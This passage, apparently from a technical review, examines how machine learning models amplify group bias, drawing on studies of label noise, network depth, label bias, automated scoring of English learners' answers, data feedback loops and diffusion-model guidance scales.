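Both groups' errors rise at these peaks. If the second group's inputs have 1% of the variance of the first's, its squared error is also about 1% as large. But its labels also have only 1% of the variance, so the two groups' errors are about equal relative to the variance of their labels. The wider gap in raw squared error would then reflect the difference in scale, and wouldn't show that the model performs worse for one group.

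The peaks make it risky to draw conclusions from two model sizes. A model with 300 parameters could look much worse than one with 600, even if a model with 100 would have done better than the one with 300. These results assume almost no penalty, so they describe an extreme case.

### Label noise and minority groups

The effect of label noise shows how misleading a ratio can be. For one type of data with balanced groups, Subramonian and colleagues derived the approximation

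ADD = c / |c − 1|

where c is the second group's noise variance divided by the first's. The table uses their formulas for the two gaps, with one input for every five examples and a noise variance of 1 in the first group.

| Noise ratio c | Gap, joint model | Gap, separate models | ADD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0 | Infinite |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 5 | 3.33 | 2.67 | 1.25 |

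The joint model's gap is largest at c = 5, where ADD is only 1.25. ADD is infinite at c = 1 because the separate models have equal errors there.

The theory also predicts the dampening seen on Coloured MNIST, where 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones had flipped labels. The error caused by noise grows as more of a model's training labels are flipped, so it should differ between separate models for red and green digits, while a joint model should make similar errors on both groups.

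The experiment tests the direction of the effect but not its size, because the prediction assumes training to convergence without a penalty, and the networks trained for only one epoch of 80 steps. Subramonian and colleagues also varied the width of the network's second-last layer, with 5% noise in both groups. As width increased, the joint gap fell and then levelled off, which fits the theory. The gap between separate models did not fall, and the researchers' simplified account of the dataset doesn't explain why.

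They also simulated a minority that made up 10% of the data and had features that the majority lacked. The model size at which the minority's error peaked depended on the number of inputs and the share of features common to both groups. In some cases, the minority still had a higher error in very wide models. This resembles Sagawa and colleagues' result, but the minority's extra features help determine its labels, so they aren't spurious in the usual sense. The simulation shows the effect of learning too little about a minority's features rather than of relying on a misleading one.

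### Why theory and experiment disagree about early training

Subramonian and colleagues predict little amplification early in training, with more later in models where ψ is above 1. Hall and colleagues found that amplification was greatest early in training and then gradually declined. Developers trying to limit amplification might therefore stop training early or train for longer, depending on which result they followed.

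Much of the disagreement comes from the measures. A model that has barely trained predicts values close to zero for everyone, so each group's squared error is close to the variance of its labels. If the variances are 4 and 3, the gap between the groups is about 1 whether they train together or separately, so ADD is also about 1. An early ADD near 1 therefore reflects the starting point and is very weak evidence of what the model is learning.

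The directional measure can change much sooner because it uses predicted classes. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1, ε is 0.3, and a barely trained model outputs +0.01 for one group and −0.01 for the other. Its average squared error is 0.988 in both groups, close to the 1.0 that a model would get by always outputting zero. But its predicted classes depend entirely on the group, so directional amplification is already at its maximum of 0.20.

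When the nonlinear network that LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed starts from small weights, its group and class signals at first grow by similar factors at each step, but the group signal has a head start that increases with the number of inputs. By the end of this short phase, the network's predictions on typical examples follow the group, even though its outputs are still small.

The theory also uses different data. Each group's inputs and labels are centred on zero, so knowing the group doesn't help to predict whether a label is positive or negative. A model therefore can't learn a correlation between group and label early in training, as it can when bias is planted in the data.

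The substitution λ = 1/t is a less likely explanation, although it is only approximate. To support it, Subramonian and colleagues cite a proof that gradient descent with very small steps has at most 1.69 times the error of the corresponding ridge regression. That limits total error, but not the gap between two groups. If ridge regression had errors of 1.0 and 0.9 on the two groups, gradient descent could have errors of 1.5 and 0.9 within the bound, making the gap six times as large.

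The two-feature example allows a direct check. With the same very small steps and plentiful data, C after training for time t is

C(t) = (α/2) · (e^(−(1−α)t) − e^(−(1+α)t))

The table compares this with the ridge formula at α = 0.5.

| Training time t | Penalty 1/t | C from ridge formula | C from gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.021 | 0.023 |
| 1.15 | 0.87 | 0.067 | 0.096 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.026 | 0.002 |

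The substitution gives roughly the right time for the peak, but it makes the peak too low and the decline too slow. In both columns, reliance on the spurious feature rises early and then falls. A linear model can therefore produce an early peak, with or without the substitution, if the data contain a spurious correlation that the measure responds to. Jain and colleagues' linear classifier also learned the spurious direction first. Linearity can't be the main reason for the disagreement either, although a nonlinear network may take much longer to recover from its early reliance on the group.

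Bell and Sagun's experiments are harder to reconcile with the theory, because k peaked early in training even though their groups were balanced. The early peak may be partly due to their use of accuracy. At the start of training, every classifier is right about half the time, so both accuracy gaps are close to zero and small differences in learning speed can change k considerably. The gaps in squared error needn't be close to zero then, which makes ADD more stable. Computing both measures from the same training runs would show whether the choice between them accounts for the early peak.

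## Measurements on data about people

In data about people, researchers don't know exactly how strong the bias is or how the groups differ, as they do when they plant the bias themselves. Most studies of such data also measure only a gap between groups, without a baseline that would show whether the model amplified it.

### Network depth

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* trained ResNets with 18, 34, 50 and 101 layers on seven image datasets and compared two groups in each. The table gives the accuracy gap between the groups in percentage points, except for the two skin-image datasets, HAM10000 and Fitzpatrick17k, where it gives the gap in AUC.

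| Dataset | Task | Groups | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Wavy hair | Gender | 6.76 | 7.23 | 7.16 | 6.95 |
| UTKFace | Gender | Race | 2.26 | 2.25 | 2.05 | 2.03 |
| FairFace | Race | Gender | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Facet | Visible face | Gender | 4.31 | 5.64 | 5.03 | 4.88 |
| HAM10000 | Malignancy | Age | 4.11 | 4.87 | 5.49 | 4.69 |
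| Fitzpatrick17k | Malignancy | Skin type | 2.92 | 2.60 | 2.35 | 3.63 |
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 2.87 | 3.85 | 3.52 | 3.16 |

The gap was wider for the largest network than for the smallest on five datasets and narrower on two. No difference was larger than the standard deviation between training runs of ResNet-18, so the results show no consistent effect of depth.

Accuracy for the worse-off group rose by 4.3 points on Waterbirds and 2.0 on FairFace, but fell slightly on CelebA, Facet and Fitzpatrick17k. A group here is everyone who shares an attribute, such as all men, whereas Sagawa and colleagues looked at combinations such as blond men. The gain on Waterbirds may be weak evidence about data on people, because many methods for reducing bias improved both accuracy and fairness on that dataset, but improving both was harder on the others. The benchmark's researchers suspect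 that spurious correlations are easier to correct than gaps between social groups, which is a reason for caution about results from planted bias in general.

The benchmark measures gaps between groups, including the gap in how often a network predicts the positive class. This gap gives indirect evidence about amplification, which the benchmark does not measure. The corresponding gap in the labels is the same for every network tested on the same images, so any change in the prediction gap from one network to another is a change in amplification.

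On CelebA, the predicted share of people with wavy hair differed between men and women by 32.8 points for ResNet-18, 33.2 for ResNet-34, 33.6 for ResNet-50 and 32.8 for ResNet-101. Depth changed amplification by less than one point, which is within the variation between runs. On Fitzpatrick17k, the difference fell from 5.5 points to 4.6 and then rose to 5.2 as depth increased. This dip is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was at least 1.2 points at every depth, although it resembles the V that Hall and colleagues found.

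The benchmark results don't rule out a V-shaped curve either, because none of the networks tested resembles the small ones in the planted-bias experiments, which had trouble learning the class at all. Even ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, and the benchmark networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet.

The researchers also tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images, without training them on these datasets. In the LLaVA-1.6 family, the average accuracy gap grew from 3.9 points at 7 billion parameters to 7.3 at 34 billion, although average accuracy rose. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, the gap was 2.9 points at 7 billion parameters, 7.7 at 32 billion and 3.4 at 72 billion. These results are weaker evidence than the ResNet comparison because models of different sizes may also differ in their training. Still, they don't suggest that size alone closes the gaps.

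### Other training settings

The choice of optimiser affected the accuracy gap more than depth or batch size did on six of the seven datasets. No optimiser was best on every dataset. Switching from SGD to Adam widened the gap on CelebA from 6.8 to 7.9 points but narrowed it on UTKFace from 3.3 to 2.3. The results of two studies of network size could therefore differ just because the studies used different optimisers.

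Changing the batch size from 32 to 1,024 had no consistent effect on the gap. On Fitzpatrick17k the gap stayed at 2.8 points even though AUC fell by about 4 points for both groups, from 89.5 to 85.5 for the worse-off group.

Using a tuned L2 penalty instead of none changed the gap by less than 0.7 points in either direction on each of the six datasets about people. Because the comparison included only no penalty and a well-chosen one, it could not have revealed a V-shaped response to increasing penalties. An L1 penalty had larger effects. On Waterbirds it narrowed the gap from 4.0 to 1.3 points, but only by cutting accuracy from 85% to 77%. On Fitzpatrick17k it lowered AUC and widened the gap.

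RandAugment, another form of regularisation, randomly alters training images. With it, accuracy or AUC for the worse-off group rose or stayed the same on all seven datasets. The gap between the groups still widened on five of them because the other group gained more. Someone who judged the method by the gap alone might reject it, even though it left neither group worse off on average.

### Wrong labels and missing people

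The planted-bias experiments changed how often the true classes occurred in each group. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) studied two other kinds of data bias. They created underrepresentation by randomly removing members of a disadvantaged group from the training data, and label bias by changing some of that group's positive labels to negative.

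The Adult dataset, which records whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, shows the difference. The table gives the share of each gender labelled as earning more than that.

| Change to the training data | Men | Women | Gap in the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 11.4% | 19.9 points |
| Remove 80% of women | 31.3% | 11.4% | 19.9 points |
| Relabel 20% of high-earning women | 31.3% | 9.1% | 22.2 points |

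Removing women at random leaves the distribution of income within each gender unchanged. Relabelling strengthens the correlation between gender and income by making some labels false, and a model that learns those labels perfectly will repeat them. In Hall and colleagues' experiments, every label remained true under a stronger correlation, so a model that learned to recognise the class perfectly would have made no mistakes.

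Ceccon and colleagues tested five tabular datasets and two collections of medical images. They grouped the people in Adult, one of the tabular datasets, in two ways. They left the test data unaltered and measured the gap between groups in true positive rate, the share of actual positives that a model classifies as positive. The results below are for logistic regression on the tabular data and neural networks on the images.

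| Dataset and grouping | Original data | Whole group removed | 20% of positives relabelled | All positives relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Crime, race | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Folktables, race | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| German credit, age | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
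| NIH chest X-rays, gender | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, skin type | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

In the Adult dataset, relabelling a fifth of the high-earning women widened the gender gap as much as removing every woman from the training data. Relabelling all of a group's positive examples widened the gap significantly in six of the eight comparisons, while removing the whole group did so in two.

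The two exceptions, COMPAS and Folktables, had the groups that were hardest to identify. A model trained to predict the group from the other features had an AUC below 0.7 on both, compared with more than 0.93 for gender in Adult and almost 1 for the chest X-rays. The experiment on underdiagnosis in the *Primer* showed the same pattern. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the features most predictive of the group from Adult, label bias had less effect on the gap.

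These results are gaps in true positive rates, not measurements of amplification. A model that perfectly reproduced the Adult labels after 20% relabelling would recognise every high-earning man and 80% of high-earning women, a gap of 0.20. Its amplification would be zero relative to the labels it had learned from, but relative to the original labels, the gap between men and women in predicted high incomes would have grown by 2.3 points. Whether the model amplifies bias therefore depends on which labels serve as the baseline.

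The results also don't show that small groups are safe. Randomly removing examples from a group keeps its share of positives the same, so it doesn't create the rare combinations of class and group that caused high errors in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments. Removal also does little harm if much the same rule predicts the label in both groups.

Ceccon and colleagues suggest that when labels are even mildly biased, it can be better to leave the disadvantaged group out of the training data. With 20% of positives relabelled, leaving the group out narrowed the gap in six of eight comparisons, but only one of these differences, for marital status in Adult, was larger than its standard deviation. The evidence for excluding the group is much weaker than the evidence for correcting labels.

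### Scoring English learners' answers

*BRIDGE the Gap* measures amplification directly. It uses answers to five questions from the California Science Test for 13- and 14-year-olds, which human raters had scored 0, 1 or 2. English learners wrote about 14% of the answers and seldom received a 2. The paper tracks how the gap between other students and English learners in the share receiving a 2 changes from human scores to model scores.

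Each question had about 200,000 answers. The researchers trained on only 1% of the training portion, or roughly 1,400 answers, to imitate a typical small dataset. About 5 to 26 of these would be top-scoring answers by English learners. The researchers fine-tuned BERT ten times for each question.

The models amplified the gap in the human scores on all five questions, by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, or 3.4% to 9.0% of the original gap. The effect was statistically significant on every question. On the averaged directional scale that Hall and colleagues used, it would be half as large, at 0.004 to 0.008. The effect is small but would matter in a statewide test, and the models' accuracy of about 89% to 94% does not reflect it.

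The researchers attribute the amplification to the small share of answers from top-scoring English learners. These answers make up less than 1% of the total, so they have little influence on the loss. The model may then treat the language of other high-scoring students as a sign of knowledge.

To test a remedy, they added 20 top-scoring answers by English learners to each training set in four ways. The table shows amplification in percentage points.

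| Added answers | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Question 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 1.32 | 0.73 | 1.56 | 1.35 | 1.19 |
| New real answers | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.34 | 1.70 | 1.31 | 0.90 |
| Repeated existing answers | 1.07 | 1.21 | 0.36 | 2.00 | 1.19 | 1.17 |
| Paraphrases of existing answers | 0.82 | 1.32 | 0.75 | 2.23 | 1.42 | 1.31 |
| Synthetic answers | −0.14 | 0.97 | 0.31 | 1.70 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

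Adding new real answers reduced amplification on four questions and increased it slightly on one. Repeating the existing answers made almost no difference on average. Pukowski and Osmani found a similar contrast between new and repeated images. The language model GPT-4o produced the synthetic answers by rewriting other students' top-scoring answers in the style of English learners. The synthetic answers reduced amplification most, although many of the differences on individual questions were within the variation between runs.

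This test does not isolate the effect of training-set size. Adding 20 answers to about 1,400 barely changes the total but considerably changes the correlation between group and score. If 5 of 200 English learners in the training data had the top score, 25 of 220 would have it afterwards, up from 2.5% to 11%. The reduction in amplification may therefore come from a less biased dataset, from more varied examples or from both.

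### Models retrained on their own predictions

Amplification can also build up if a model's predictions become training data for the next model. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, simulated this by adding examples to a dataset in rounds, some labelled by humans and the rest by the latest model. After each round, they trained a new model on everything collected so far.

They measured how far the bias of the predictions moved from that of the original human labels, so this is amplification with a fixed baseline. How far it can go depends on calibration, by which they mean something other than accurate confidence. A training method is well calibrated in their sense if its models' predictions are about as biased as the labels they learned from. If the two differ by at most δ, and each round adds m human-labelled and k model-labelled examples, then

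amplification ≤ δ · (m + k)/m

If the model supplies four fifths of the new labels, it can become at most 5δ more biased than the human labels, because they keep diluting the bias it adds to the dataset. Once the process settles, the training data are at most 4δ more biased than the human labels, and the model adds another δ. The bound assumes that δ doesn't increase as the dataset grows.

Taori and Hashimoto tested this on imSitu, using activities in which 60% to 80% of the people were women. The first model labelled about 90% of the people as women, when the true share was about 70%. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when the model supplied four fifths of the new labels and 95% when it supplied half. In activities that mostly showed men, the predicted share of women fell below 10%. These models predicted gender as well as the activity, so the result is closer to the T→A direction than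 to A→T.

A second experiment, on artificial images resembling CIFAR-10, showed the effect of data quantity more clearly. Half of the images were of dogs. The dataset grew from 50,000 to 500,000 images over 90 rounds, with the model supplying four fifths of the new labels, and the predicted share of dogs rose by only 0.8 points. The share rose more when the researchers trained each new model on a random 50,000 of the available images, so the larger training set had evidently kept δ smaller. Amplification also stayed limited when they changed the initial dataset size or trained for only five epochs. The experiment has no groups, so it measures overprediction of a class.

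Longer training reduced a fine-tuned GPT-2 language model's overuse of quotation marks. With beam search, which looks for the most probable text, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7 quotation marks per output over 13 rounds. Training for five times as many epochs reduced the final average to 0.8. Taori and Hashimoto expected this because models that fit their training data almost exactly can reproduce its proportions instead of always choosing the most common answer. But the model also became much worse at predicting new text and copied more from its training data. The experiment didn't measure bias about social groups, so it doesn't show that overfitting makes a language model fairer.

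### Conditions without a direct test

None of these studies measured directional amplification on data about people while varying training time, training-set size or weight decay separately. The benchmark varied weight decay but measured gaps rather than amplification, and it stopped training after ten epochs without improvement. The scoring study measured amplification but kept its training settings fixed. Patel and colleagues followed a language model through training, but their measure had no baseline in the data.

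There is slightly more evidence on capacity. Iofinova and colleagues measured amplification on celebrity faces, but they removed weights from networks instead of training networks of different sizes. The benchmark's prediction rates add indirect evidence on depth. For dataset bias, Ceccon and colleagues made controlled changes to the labels but measured only gaps.

The science-test answers could fill several of these gaps. The researchers kept the other 99% of the training data only as a source of extra answers, so they could now train models on 1%, 10% and 100% of the data, save each model after every epoch and repeat the training with several values of weight decay. This would show whether a fine-tuned language model follows the patterns that Hall and colleagues found in image networks.

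### Sampling settings in diffusion models

Even a complete set of such experiments would not account for all amplification in models that generate images. Roos and colleagues also trained a model on faces in which most people labelled "young" were women and most labelled "old" were men. As with their model of coloured digits, the number of steps and the guidance scale determined whether the generated images reduced or amplified the bias in the training data.

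They also prompted Stable Diffusion for portraits of a lawyer. Depending on the number of steps, between 94.9% and 98.7% of them fitted the gender stereotype, so the share of exceptions varied almost fourfold. Image quality stopped improving well before the bias stopped rising. This shows that the bias changed, but not whether the model amplified it, because nobody had established what share of lawyers in the training data fitted the stereotype.

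Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, separated the contribution of guidance from that of the trained model:

total bias = (group's share at the chosen guidance scale − its share at a reference scale) + (its share at the reference scale − the target share)

They call the first bracket guidance bias and the second model bias. A positive total for the majority group is amplification if the target is the group's share in the training data. If the target is an equal split, the total measures only the distance from that split.

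A small preference for the majority group in the guidance can quickly increase that group's share as the guidance scale rises. Suppose 70% of images show the majority group at a scale of 1, and each further unit of guidance multiplies the ratio of majority to minority images by 1.2. At a scale of 5, the majority's share would be 83%. This simplified calculation follows from how guidance reweights images, which real generation only approximates.

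Kim and colleagues found that the majority's share rose with the guidance scale in FLUX.2, a recent image generator. In a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned by other researchers to reduce bias, the group shares drifted from their target as the scale changed. Changing only the guidance step made the shares more stable in both models. Comparisons of training conditions in diffusion models therefore need to use the same sampling settings for every model, and preferably several settings, since a model that looks less biased at one guidance scale may not be at another.
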